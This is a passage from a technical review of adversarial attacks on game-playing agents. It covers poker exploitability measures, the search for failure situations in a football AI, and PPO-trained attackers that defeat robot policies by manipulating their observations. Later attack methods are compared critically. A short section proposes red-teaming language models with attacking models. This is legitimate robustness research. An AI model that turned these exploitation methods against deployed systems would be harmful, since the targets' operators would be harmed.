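| Act1 | 2,429 | 3,302 | 3,302 |

Every program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where the winning margins in matches among the top three were less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

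Judged by the first column alone, the two Hyperborean programs would have seemed safer than a player who always folds. LBR did worse in that column because it places large bets before it has much information about the victim's hand. Betting early also lowers its winnings against a player who always calls. The best response to that player is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything on any hand that is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won 34 when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait until the third round.

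Most of LBR's winnings came from bet sizes that the programs had prepared for, which suggests that their main weakness was merging similar hands. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but plans only for folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in. Limited to those four actions, LBR lost 536, although an exact best response with the same limits wins 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403 against the same program.

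LBR also lost to DeepStack, a later no-limit program, by more than 350. *DeepStack* (2017) suggests that either finding the program's weaknesses takes a deeper look-ahead, or the program is much less exploitable. The loss of 536 is a reason not to assume the second explanation. Still, LBR failed under a variety of settings, which is some evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws that made earlier programs lose thousands.

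### Learning combined with search

Instead of making LBR's assumption about future betting, *OpenHoldem* (2020) trains a poker attacker by reinforcement learning. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues combine learning with tree search. Their method, information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response (ISMCTS-BR), also works outside poker.

Before each move, ISMCTS-BR simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation draws the victim's hidden information from the exact distribution implied by the victim's policy and past actions. It then takes the victim's moves from that policy and chooses the attacker's moves by search. When the simulation reaches a new position, a neural network estimates the attacker's expected payoff from there. The network learns from game results and from the moves the search favored. Like LBR, ISMCTS-BR needs the victim's action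 probabilities or an approximation of them.

ISMCTS-BR came close to the exact answer where Timbers and colleagues could check it. In seven small games, it reached between 95% and 99.9% of the exact figure against strategies that roughly approximated an equilibrium. In limit hold'em, it earned 90% of the maximum against a player choosing actions at random, while LBR earned 65%.

This accuracy didn't carry over to no-limit hold'em. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 per hand, less than a third of the 4,020 that LBR had won from the original. Unless the reconstruction was much harder to exploit, the learned attack missed at least two-thirds of the possible winnings. LBR had benefited from a hand-chosen rule restricting it to checking and calling for two rounds, which ISMCTS-BR did not have.

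Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go programs trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns board games through self-play and search. The attack won about 20% of its games against one program and 40% against the other. When they trained the attack in stages, first against a victim that simulated one continuation per move and eventually against one that simulated 800, it won around 90%.

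Timbers and colleagues had treated the 20% victim as the less exploitable one, although it won only 23% of its games against the other. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because an attacker that plays each colour half the time must win more than half its games to prove any exploitability, and neither of the first attempts did. The jump to 90% also shows how much the result depended on the attacker's training.

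Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds with a rough equilibrium strategy. The two had almost equal exploitability, at 1 and 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to exploit the rough equilibrium strategy.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Exact calculation of the best attack now works in much larger games than Kuhn or Leduc poker, though not in full no-limit hold'em. The largest of the five games in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues has 29 billion states. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses their best-response software for a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Its agents learn a model of the game, but the paper computes best responses in the true game, so errors in the learned model can't hide an agent's weaknesses.

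In larger games, researchers still have to rely on match results. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training method that lowers exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with competing methods in mid-sized games, but uses head-to-head play to evaluate it in larger ones. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) used a single graphics processor to train a no-limit hold'em program that plays about as well as the latest Slumbot. Match results were a poor guide to the older programs' worst-case performance, so matching Slumbot is almost no evidence of how well this program would do against the best attack.

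In tiny games, a learned attacker can come close to the maximum without being given the victim's identity. Murgoci and colleagues trained one network against a varied pool of opponents and gave it access to earlier hands against its current opponent. Against seven simple Kuhn poker players, it earned about 0.38 per hand. Applying the calculation from the start of this section to the players' published strategies gives an average maximum of about 0.41. A network trained only through self-play earned about 0.03.

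*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) relied only on learned attacks to measure the exploitability of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Attackers earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. An attacker that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Solly may well have become less exploitable, but the attackers' earnings would also have fallen if its weaknesses had only become harder for this training method to find.

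### Searching for situations in which a victim errs

One can also search for situations that the victim handles badly, instead of training an attacker. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, applied a search method called MADRID to a victim called TiZero, a team of ten agents that had trained for 45 days to play simulated football.

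MADRID varies the starting positions of the players and the ball, and uses 51 reference teams (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots). From each starting position, a reference team plays against TiZero for 128 steps, and TiZero plays against itself. A goal counts as 1 for the side that scores it and −1 for the other. The reference team's result minus TiZero's result against itself is an estimate of TiZero's *regret*, the amount it loses by not playing optimally. The expected difference is a lower bound on the true regret because the reference team may not play optimally either.

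MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and stores the worst situation found so far for each cell and reference team. It repeatedly picks a stored situation, moves the players and ball slightly, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is higher. From random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference teams. In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero.

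The size of these regrets is less certain, because each estimate averages only four repetitions, and a search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates tends to keep some that are high by chance. Videos of the games are stronger evidence that the errors are real, because they show TiZero passing to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into its own goal.

An opponent in a real match can't place all the players where it likes, so a mistake from one of these positions doesn't prove that anyone could exploit it from kick-off. Some of the weaknesses depend less on the starting position. TiZero's players always sprint and try to block an opponent instead of tackling, which any opponent could try to exploit by slowing down. In one example, a slow-moving attacker walked past three of them and scored.

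## Experiments with simulated robots

MADRID searches for positions in which a victim errs. Five years earlier, Gleave and colleagues had taken a more direct approach, using a standard learning algorithm to train an opponent to cause errors. They counted how often this opponent won. Later work on learned attacks builds on this experiment.

### Four games and eleven victims

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against eleven of the networks that OpenAI researchers had already released from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Gleave told Filan (2020) in an interview that using existing networks seemed fairer, because nobody could then blame the results on badly trained victims.

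| Game | Victim wins if | Attacker wins if | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | it reaches the finish line | the victim never gets there | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | it kicks the ball between the goalposts | no goal follows and the attacker stays near the goal | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | the attacker falls first | the victim falls first | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | the attacker falls first | the victim falls first | 4 |

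The robots in the first three games are two-legged Humanoids, and those in the last are four-legged Ants. Each victim had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Early training also rewarded basic skills such as standing up, then gradually shifted to rewarding the result of the game.

A victim observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The opponent's positions take up 24 numbers for a Humanoid and 15 for an Ant. An attacker that never touches the victim can influence it only through these numbers.

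### Training the attacker with PPO

Because the victims were fixed, Gleave and colleagues needed only black-box access to them and an ordinary single-agent algorithm, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), to train adversaries. The victims had also been trained with PPO.

PPO alternates between playing and updating. The attacker first plays with its current policy for a batch of time steps, 16,384 in this case. A second network estimates the return to expect from each situation. An action's *advantage*, A, is how much better things went after it than that network expected. PPO then adjusts the policy to raise the average, over the batch, of

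min[ rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ].

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one (for continuous actions, a ratio of probability densities). The clip function moves r to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε was 0.2. For an action with an advantage of 2, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises the expression from 2 to 2.4, but raising r further to 1.5 leaves it at 2.4. Removing the gain from larger changes is useful because the batch came from the old policy and is poor evidence about a very different one.

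Gleave told Filan that he had not expected training to work with a reward only at the end of each game, but that his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying. His doubt was reasonable because an untrained blocker moves more or less at random, and a random blocker won fewer than one game in a hundred, so the algorithm had very few wins to learn from at first.

Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the training any victim had needed. But Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim from different random starting weights and reported the best, and they had already tried 100 combinations of PPO settings on two of the games. Finding the attack therefore took more computation than the 3% suggests, though still not much by the standards of the field.

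### Win rates

The table compares the attacker's win rate with those of other opponents facing the same victims. The "normal opponent" is the most successful opponent produced by self-play, and the Sumo row is for the middle one of the three victims. Some of the numbers come from Gleave and colleagues' slides on the work.

| Game | Attacker | Normal opponent | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
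| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 47% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 80% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 71% | under 1% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker never stood up or touched the runner. In Kick and Defend, the attacking goalie did not try to block the ball. It writhed on the ground with its limbs contorted, and the kicker failed to kick properly or fell over.

An attacker that lies down in Sumo loses at once, so there it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. This won 88% of games against the first victim, which fell over while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims it won only 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did. (Elsewhere in the paper the three figures are 87%, 63% and 44%.)

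Each win rate comes from 1,000 games and would vary slightly if the same two policies played another 1,000. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a win rate p over n games. It is √(0.86 × 0.14/1,000), or 1.1 percentage points, for 86% and 1.6 points for 47%. Two standard errors on either side of each win rate give ranges of roughly 84–88% and 44–50%. The 39-point gap between the attacker and the normal opponent is about 20 times its own standard error of 1.9 points, so luck in the games can't explain it. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the attacker's 8-point deficit in Sumo, which is nearly four standard errors.

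Reporting the best of five attackers slightly inflates the win rate if the same games are used to choose the attacker and to measure its win rate. If all five were equally good, the highest measured rate would be too high by about 1.2 standard errors on average, or 1.3 percentage points at a win rate of 86%.

The formula accounts only for chance within the games, not for how much the result would change with a new training run or another victim, and You Shall Not Pass had just one victim. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent re-implementation, trained new attackers against the same victims. The new attackers won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans they won 70%, 12% and 36% against the three victims. The drop from 62% to 12% against the second Sumo victim is far too large to be sampling error, so the training run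 or details of the software must matter a great deal.

### A changed rule in Sumo

In the original Sumo game, a wrestler that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss, so that an attacker could win without contact. If the first victim lost any matches by falling before contact, those matches would have been draws under the original rule.

Even under the original rules, the victim had good reason to learn to stay on its feet, because a draw took 1,000 points from both wrestlers, the same penalty as for a loss. But under those rules a normal opponent also lost 1,000 points when its rival fell over untouched, so normal opponents had no reason to learn how to cause such falls. The new rule therefore favours the attacker in the comparison with normal opponents.

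Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that penalties for both sides after a draw and bonuses for good form make a game non-zero-sum. An attacker that maximises its own reward then doesn't necessarily minimise the victim's, so they changed the training objective, as the next section describes.

### Surprise, contact or confusion

Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the attacker's success in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. A robot lying on the ground is a strange opponent for the runner, but the random and motionless opponents were also unlike anything the victims had met late in training, and they almost never won in these two games. In Kick and Defend, unfamiliarity may explain part of the attacker's success, since kickers failed in 30% to 50% of games even against random or motionless opponents.

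The wrestlers were not generally fragile either. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* describes a test in which a wrestler, with no opponent in view, had to stay standing in simulated wind, which it had never experienced. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a robot that had only learned to walk averaged 179.

To find out whether the attacker was physically getting in the way, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in its observation with fixed values from a typical starting position and left its network unchanged. If the attacker had been winning by obstruction, a runner that couldn't see it should have done no better. The table shows how often each runner won:

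| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 53% | 14% |
| Blinded | 22% | 99% |

The blinded runner almost always reached the line, so the attacker must have been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal Bayesian agent, which never expects to do worse with more information because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner hadn't learned to ignore an attacker that posed no physical threat. Blinding the runner is not a real defence, because it then usually loses to a blocker that stands up and blocks.

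The re-implementation found the same thing in You Shall Not Pass, where its blinded runner also won 99% of games against the attacker. In the other games, blinding made the victim worse in most match-ups, including most of those against attackers. This is probably because of how the re-implementation blinded the victim. The victim observes its opponent's position relative to its own, and the re-implementation kept this relative position constant, so the opponent appeared to move with the victim. According to the re-implementation, the original software updated the position as the victim moved. Gleave and colleagues report a trend similar to the runner's in all their games, but the evidence from blinding is strongest for the runner.

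### Why the win rates do not rank the policies

Neither the runners nor the blockers can be ranked by strength, because which one does better depends on the opponent. The sighted runner does 31 points better than the blinded one against the normal blocker but 85 points worse against the attacker. The attacker does better than the normal blocker against the sighted runner but much worse against the blinded one.

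The four policies also form a loop. The sighted runner beats the normal blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the attacker, which beats the sighted runner. The evidence for the first result is weak, because the sighted runner won 53% of 1,000 games, only 1.9 standard errors above half. The reversal in the table doesn't depend on that result.

Such loops are surprising in these games because skill normally decides the winner. As Gleave points out in the interview, an amateur can't expect to beat a professional footballer in a penalty shootout. He also gives an artificial example of how a loop can still arise, in which a perfect player is modified to resign whenever it detects one particular weak opponent. The player is still nearly perfect, but that opponent now beats it every time. A single quirk in one policy is therefore enough to create a loop, and it can't be detected from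 the policy's good record against everyone else.

### Bodies and activations

Gleave and colleagues suspected that an attacker does better when it controls more of the victim's observation. They compared the two Sumo games, which have the same task but different robot bodies. The attacker won between 44% and 87% of games with Humanoids, whose positions are described by 24 numbers, but at most 12% with Ants, whose positions are described by 15.

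The comparison is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because an Ant is also much harder to knock off balance. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that an Ant, with four legs and a low centre of mass, stays up if it applies constant force to its joints, while a Humanoid has to balance all the time. Filan suggested testing an Ant attacker against a Humanoid victim, which would help to separate the two explanations, but the released victims had not trained for such a match. The number of dimensions also can't explain why the same attack won twice as often against one Humanoid wrestler as against another with the same body.

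In the re-implementation, the Ant attackers seem to have been no more effective than opponents that moved at random or stayed still. The victims won between 60% and 71% of games against the attackers, and between 59% and 77% against those other opponents.

For the remaining analysis, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations from each victim's policy network over 20,000 time steps per opponent. They used the activations from games against one normal opponent to fit a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes data as a mix of bell-shaped distributions and can assign a likelihood to new activations. Activations from games against the attacker were the least likely, and those from games against the random opponent were slightly more likely. Activations from games against other normal opponents were almost ordinary, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unusual as those from games against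 the random opponent.

The attacker pushes the victim's network into an unusual state, but this can't fully explain its wins, since the random opponent does nearly the same and hardly ever wins outside Kick and Defend. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim could monitor its own activations and switch to a cautious policy when they look unusual. In Sumo Humans, the victim would also switch against some normal opponents.

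Gleave offered Filan a guess about the mechanism. The way a goalie faces may usually predict which way it will dive, and the kicker may have learned to step to the other side. If the goalie twists its body to an extreme, the kicker could take such a large step that it loses its balance. The study did not test this explanation.

### How self-play missed the attack

The normal blocker had faced the runner for hundreds of millions of steps without learning to win by lying down. One reason may be its reward. In the original game, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and 0 if it was not, and it lost 1,000 points if the runner got through. The attacker wins 86% of games, but it does so on the ground, so it would earn nothing for its wins and average −140 points per game. A normal blocker that wins 47% of games and is standing after each win would average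 −60. The normal blocker would thus score higher under the original rewards, even though the attacker wins almost twice as often.

But rewards are probably only part of the explanation. Gleave told Filan that the team also took normal opponents from self-play and trained them further with the attack method. They didn't improve, although they started from a far better position than an untrained network. Gleave thinks self-play had reached a *local equilibrium*, where small changes to either policy don't help but a very different policy would. Filan added that a copy of an agent starts with the agent's blind spots, unlike a network with random weights. In the games with two different roles, each side had still trained against only one partner, so training put no pressure on either side to fix a weakness that its partner never exploited.

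### Retraining the runner

The obvious remedy is to train the victim against the attacker. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), the runner trained for another 20 million steps, playing half of its games against the attacker and half against a normal blocker. That attacker's win rate fell from 86% to 11%, and the runner became only slightly worse against the normal blocker.

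The team then froze the retrained runner and ran the attack again from the start, and the new attacker won 88% of games. Instead of flailing on the ground, it tripped the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust. This reading has some merit, since tripping requires contact and is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. However, the best known attack won as often after retraining as before, so the measured lower bound on the runner's weakness had not improved.

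The new attacker also won 76% of games against the *original* runner, so most of the weakness it exploited must have existed before the retraining, and the first attack had been easier for PPO to find. This result comes from one round of retraining with one runner. A later section covers experiments that repeat the cycle.

### One family of victims

All eleven victims came from one research team, one simulator and one training method. Gleave and colleagues list this as a limitation in their slides. They add that the attacker's actions affect the victim's observations in an unusually simple way, by changing the position of the attacker's body.

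The victims' creators had warned that long training against a single opponent produces policies that do badly against opponents from other training runs. In their tests, Humanoid wrestlers trained in a pool of three beat wrestlers trained alone. Victims from a larger and more varied pool might have resisted the attack better, though members of a pool can also share a weakness.

In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, the two games with unequal roles, the attacker also had the easier role. A goalie wins if the kicker does nothing, so it only has to make the kicker malfunction. An attacking kicker would have to confuse the goalie and then get up and score. Gleave told Filan that early attempts with the kicker as attacker had worked less well, and that the team did not return to them after improving its method. The high win rates in these games are therefore stronger evidence about victims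 that must complete a difficult task to win than about victims that win by default.

The victims were also not the strongest agents of their time. Gleave said they were pretty good kickers but "not about to win the World Cup". He expected agents that look several moves ahead, such as the Go program AlphaGo, to be much harder to attack, because the attacker would have to fool them even when they could see the consequences of a bad move.

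## Experiments that compare ways of training an attacker

Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with PPO and a reward that depended only on the result of the game. Later researchers changed the reward or gave the attacker more information about the victim, and usually reported a higher win rate than this method. Several tested on You Shall Not Pass, so their results can be compared.

### Why a win-or-lose reward can stall

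PPO learns from differences between outcomes. If the attacker loses every game in a batch, the results give no reason to prefer one action over another, so PPO learns nothing from them. If the attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning each game, about 90% of batches of 100 games contain no wins.

Random variation rarely produces a first win if winning takes sustained effort. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier attackers explored only by adding noise to their actions. Such noise mostly cancels out. For example, someone who steps left or right at random is typically only about ten steps from the start after 100 steps.

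An attacker that wins some games can still get stuck on a mediocre attack. Suppose a blocker makes two decisions per game, each time lying down or blocking. Lying down twice wins 60% of games, blocking twice wins every game, and doing one of each never wins. If the blocker lies down with probability 0.7 at each decision, choosing to lie down at one decision wins 0.7 × 60% = 42% of games, while choosing to block wins 30%. Training therefore makes it lie down more often, until it always does and wins 60%. It then stays there because changing either decision alone would lose every game.

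### Rewarding changes in the victim's behaviour

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker something to learn from before it wins. They added this term to PPO's objective:

λ × (change in the victim's next action − change in the victim's next observation).

The victim has usually learned to act well through self-play, so an unusual action is probably a worse one. The subtraction favours attacks that change the victim's behaviour a lot by changing its observations only a little.

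To calculate this term, the attacker has to predict how the victim would respond to an action the attacker didn't take. It trains one network to predict the victim's next observation and another to imitate the victim's policy. The attacker needs a record of the victim's observations and actions, which Gleave and colleagues' attacker did not use, but it doesn't need the victim's weights.

The weight λ changes from step to step. The attacker uses the imitation network to estimate how strongly the victim's action depends on the part of the observation that describes the attacker, and λ is larger when the dependence is stronger. In You Shall Not Pass, the plain attack won about 50% of games on average over eight training runs. Adding the term with a constant λ left the average at about 50%, a randomly varying λ lowered it to about 40%, and the estimated λ raised it to about 60%. In a simulated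 game of Pong, the full method won 100% of games and the plain attack won 90%.

The method's results depend on how it measures a change. With straight-line distance, it did worse than the plain attack. Wu and colleagues compared the alternatives against the same runner they used to measure the gain, so some of the ten points may come from fitting the method to that runner.

### Games in which both players can lose

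Guo and colleagues trained the attacker to maximise its own expected return minus the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game this difference is twice the attacker's expected return, so the best attack is the same as when the attacker maximises only its own return. In other games the best attack can be very different.

In Sumo, a draw gives both wrestlers −1,000 points, the same as a loss, so an attacker that maximises its own points gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw. If a win earns 1,000, the attacker's points minus the victim's are −2,000 after a loss and 0 after a draw, so training on this difference strongly rewards avoiding a loss. In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues' attacker learned to jump out of the arena before the victim touched it, which counts as a draw, and it avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Blinding the victim barely changed the result, so this attack exploits the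 scoring rules rather than a flaw in how the victim reacts to its opponent.

The method needs the victim's reward at each step, but not the victim's observations or network. With the victim fixed, the attacker can learn to predict the victim's expected return from its own observations.

The largest gain was in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the new attack won 98% of games and the older one won 31%. Players also earn rewards during the game, and the older attack maximised the attacker's total reward, which it could increase without hurting the victim much. An attacker rewarded only for winning, like those in the original robot experiments, might therefore have won more than 31% of games. Testing one would have shown how much of the gain came from correcting the objective.

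The difference between the attacker's and victim's returns is also an imperfect measure of harm. Suppose one attack gives the attacker a return of 5 and the victim −1, while another gives the attacker 0 and the victim −4. The first has the larger difference, 6 against 4, but the second harms the victim more.

Guo and colleagues prove that, with exact calculation, no update makes the difference smaller. The proof relies on a heavy penalty for changing the policy. At γ = 0.99, the part of the penalty that concerns the victim's return is almost 40,000 times the largest advantage, which would make learning extremely slow. The working algorithm instead uses PPO's clipping, which the proof doesn't cover. Even steady improvement wouldn't guarantee an optimal attack, since the blocker that got stuck at 60% had improved steadily up to that point.

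### Paying the attacker to explore

Another approach rewards the attacker for trying new things. *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combines this curiosity reward with information about the victim. According to Zheng and colleagues, the attack won 76% of games in You Shall Not Pass but needs the victim's value function. Developers use that function only in training, so an attacker is unlikely to have it.

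Zheng and colleagues designed four bonuses that do not need it:

- State coverage rewards the attacker for spreading play evenly over many different situations.
- Policy coverage rewards situations that have been rare throughout training, not just in the latest batch.
- Risk rewards luring the victim towards a chosen state, by default the one it started in.
- Divergence rewards the attacker for acting differently from its own earlier policies.

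There are too many states to count visits to each one, so the program calculates the coverage bonuses by measuring how far a state is from similar ones in its records. A state with no close neighbours counts as new.

With the policy-coverage bonus and a rule that adjusts its weight, the attack won 83.9% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 59.6% for the plain attack. In Kick and Defend, the rates were 57.0% and 47.0%. Going by the paper's formula, the important part of the bonus was novelty in the victim's states. When the bonus counted only the attacker's own states, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell back to about 60%.

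The plain attacker collapsed on the ground, while the one with the bonus moved to intercept the runner, which looks much more like ordinary blocking. The attacker with the bonus may have won mainly because it blocked better than agents trained by self-play, so its wins are weaker evidence of a strange flaw in the runner.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the bonuses on attackers that falsify a single robot's observations, and none reliably strengthened the attack. In one walking task, the victim scored 0.95 without an attack, 0.85 under an attack with no bonus, and −0.04 under an attack with the risk bonus. In a maze, the risk bonus weakened the attack, and the victim scored 0.97 with it and 0.32 without it.

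### Reading the victim's internal state

An attacker with white-box access can read the victim's activations during play. This helps most when the victim remembers something that the attacker can't otherwise observe. In the copycat game with a faulty sensor, the best attack earned 7.7 because the attacker couldn't see what the victim had read. An attacker that could see this would know the victim's next move in every round after the first and would earn 9.5.

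If the victim has no memory and the attacker already sees the full state, the victim's activations add no information, so access to them does not make the best possible attack stronger. They may still help the attacker learn, because they summarize how the victim represents the situation. In experiments, attackers that could observe the victim's internal state at every step learned faster at the start and ended up stronger than attackers that could not.

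Wu and colleagues tested a different use of white-box access. They replaced their imitation of the victim's policy with the real network when calculating the added term. The win rate hardly changed, so the imitation was already good enough for that purpose.

### Rewards written by a language model

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used the language model GPT-4o to write the attacker's reward function as code. In each of four rounds, the model wrote four candidates, and an attacker trained briefly with each. The model then picked the best candidate and used the training results to write the next four.

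The resulting functions are detailed. In Sumo, the attacker earns points for standing upright, staying close to its opponent and having the better position in the ring. The weight on fighting rather than standing starts at 0.3 and rises with the attacker's win rate.

A further step is to find critical states, the moments when a bad action would hurt the victim most. An extra network chooses 20 to 40 such moments, the victim's actions at those moments are replaced with random ones, and the network is rewarded if this makes the victim do badly. In You Shall Not Pass, these replacements raised the victim's failure rate from 52% to 79%, while the same number at random moments raised it only to 57%. The attacker itself can't replace the victim's actions, so it trains further with a bonus similar to Wu and colleagues', which it receives only at critical moments.

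Against the runner, the plain attack won 51% of games, the attack with written rewards won 80%, and the version that also used critical states won 85%. Across three robot games and three driving tasks, written rewards raised the plain attack's success rate by 19 to 29 percentage points, and critical states raised it by another 3 to 7.

The published reward functions for the robot games don't seem to target the victim's particular weaknesses, although Jiang and colleagues say that the rewards do. The one for You Shall Not Pass rewards the blocker for staying upright and keeping itself in front of the runner, which would help against any runner. Much of the gain may therefore come from teaching the attacker to play well in general.

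The paper calls the attack black-box, but the attacker sees the victim's observations, and the published reward functions use the victim's reward. The paper's prompt also invites the language model to write code that queries the victim's policy with altered observations. This access is closer to what Wang and colleagues call gray-box.

### Attacks by a neutral third party

The attacker can be a bystander rather than the victim's opponent or teammate. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains agents that share the victim's environment but take no part in its task, such as other cars at an intersection. Every other agent stays fixed.

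A bystander may not have access to the victim's reward or observe most of the game, so the method builds a reward from ways the victim can fail, such as suffering damage or being delayed. An LSTM estimates the reward at each step from the bystanders' partial observations. It is trained on complete games so that its estimates for each game add up to a score for the final result. The attacker therefore gets feedback throughout the game, even though the result is available only at the end.

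In a StarCraft II duel between two soldiers, neutral soldiers reduced the victim's win rate from 100% to 4%. At a simulated intersection, three neutral cars reduced a single victim car's success rate from 72% to 28%. These figures compare the attack with no attack. Three extra cars make an intersection harder to cross however they drive, so it would have been more informative to compare the attack with three cars driving at random.

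The estimated reward helped most where the victim's task was easy. On a simulated highway, it lowered the victims' success rate by about 90%, compared with 25% for a traditional reward. On the hardest StarCraft II map, both lowered the win rate by about 90%. This may be because a victim that is already close to failing will often fail even under a clumsy attack, so the attacker wins often enough to learn from the traditional reward.

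### Language models as victims

A language model whose weights and settings stay fixed while it plays a game also counts as a fixed victim. Zheng and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that red-teaming (the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave) can be treated as a two-player game in which one language model attacks another.

The existence proof also applies directly if messages and games have a maximum length. The model's memory is then the transcript plus any hidden instructions or private reasoning that the attacker can't read.

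Exploration is likely to be the main difficulty. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token messages. An attacker that changes tokens at random and learns only whether it won could search for a very long time without finding a message that works.

### What an added reward does to the best attack

The existence proof still applies when a bonus is a bounded reward for each step, but the attack that is best for the combined reward may not be best for winning. Suppose the total bonus per game always lies between 0 and D, and the attacker maximises its win rate plus τ times the bonus. The attack that maximises this sum has a win rate at most τD below the highest possible, because the bonus can't make up for a larger loss. With D = 2 and τ = 0.05, the limit is 10 percentage points. If τ shrinks to zero during training,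 so does the limit, though the attacker may still get stuck in a local optimum.

Zheng and colleagues try to limit this distortion with a rule that adjusts τ. They set τ = 1/(1 + λ), where λ starts at 0, rises when the attacker's results get worse and falls when they improve. With a step size of 10, a drop of ten points in the win rate raises λ from 0 to 1 and halves the bonus, and an equal recovery restores it. An attacker that improves steadily keeps the full bonus to the end, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the final attack is optimal for winning. The rule produced the strongest attack in four of their nine tasks with sparse rewards. In the walking task, it weakened the attack. The best attack with the rule left the victim at 0.80, while the risk bonus without the rule brought it down to −0.04.

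Coverage bonuses also change the problem because they depend on how often the attacker visits each state, not just on the current state. If a game allows a visit to only one of two rooms, the attacker can cover both evenly only by choosing between them at random with equal probability. The earlier argument that an attacker never needs to randomise therefore fails for the combined objective. The policy-coverage and divergence bonuses also depend on what the attacker did earlier in training, so the same behaviour can earn a bonus at one point in training and none later.

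One kind of bonus is harmless. Give each state s a score φ(s), and pay the attacker γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over a game of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀),

because all the scores in between cancel. If every final state has a score of zero, the total depends only on where the game started, so the bonus can't change which attack is best. It can still speed up learning by rewarding progress early.

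Jiang and colleagues' reward functions for Sumo and You Shall Not Pass contain a term of this form, but it doesn't fully cancel because the code uses the same opponent position for both scores in a step and doesn't set the final score to zero. The code also penalizes energy use, so an attack that uses less energy can earn more reward than one that wins more often.

The neutral attackers' estimated rewards would be harmless if they always added up to the true result and γ were 1. When γ is less than 1, later rewards are discounted, so an attack that earns its estimated reward early can look better than an equally successful one that earns it late.

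### How fair the comparisons are

The table shows attackers' win rates in You Shall Not Pass. Wu and colleagues used the same released runner as Gleave and colleagues, and the others probably did too.

| Experiment | Plain attack | Changed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86% | – |
| Wu and colleagues | about 50% | about 60% |
| Guo and colleagues | 52% | 74% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 60% | 84% |
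| Jiang and colleagues | 51% | 85% |

Each modified attack beat the plain attack from the same experiment, but none beat the 86% that Gleave and colleagues got with the plain method. That 86% comes from the best of five runs after a search over PPO settings, whereas Wu and colleagues report an average over eight runs and attribute their lower plain result to random starting conditions. The newer methods may well make a strong attack easier to find, but in this game they haven't been shown to find attacks that the plain method would miss after careful tuning and several runs.

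Jiang and colleagues also ran Guo and colleagues' method and got 74%, the same as in the original experiment, so its improvement is the best supported in the table. Zheng and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it is identical to the plain attack in a zero-sum game, but this is true only if the reward depends only on the result.

Eight runs are better than one but still too few to measure small differences reliably. If win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of 5 points. Wu and colleagues' 10-point gain would then be only two standard errors.

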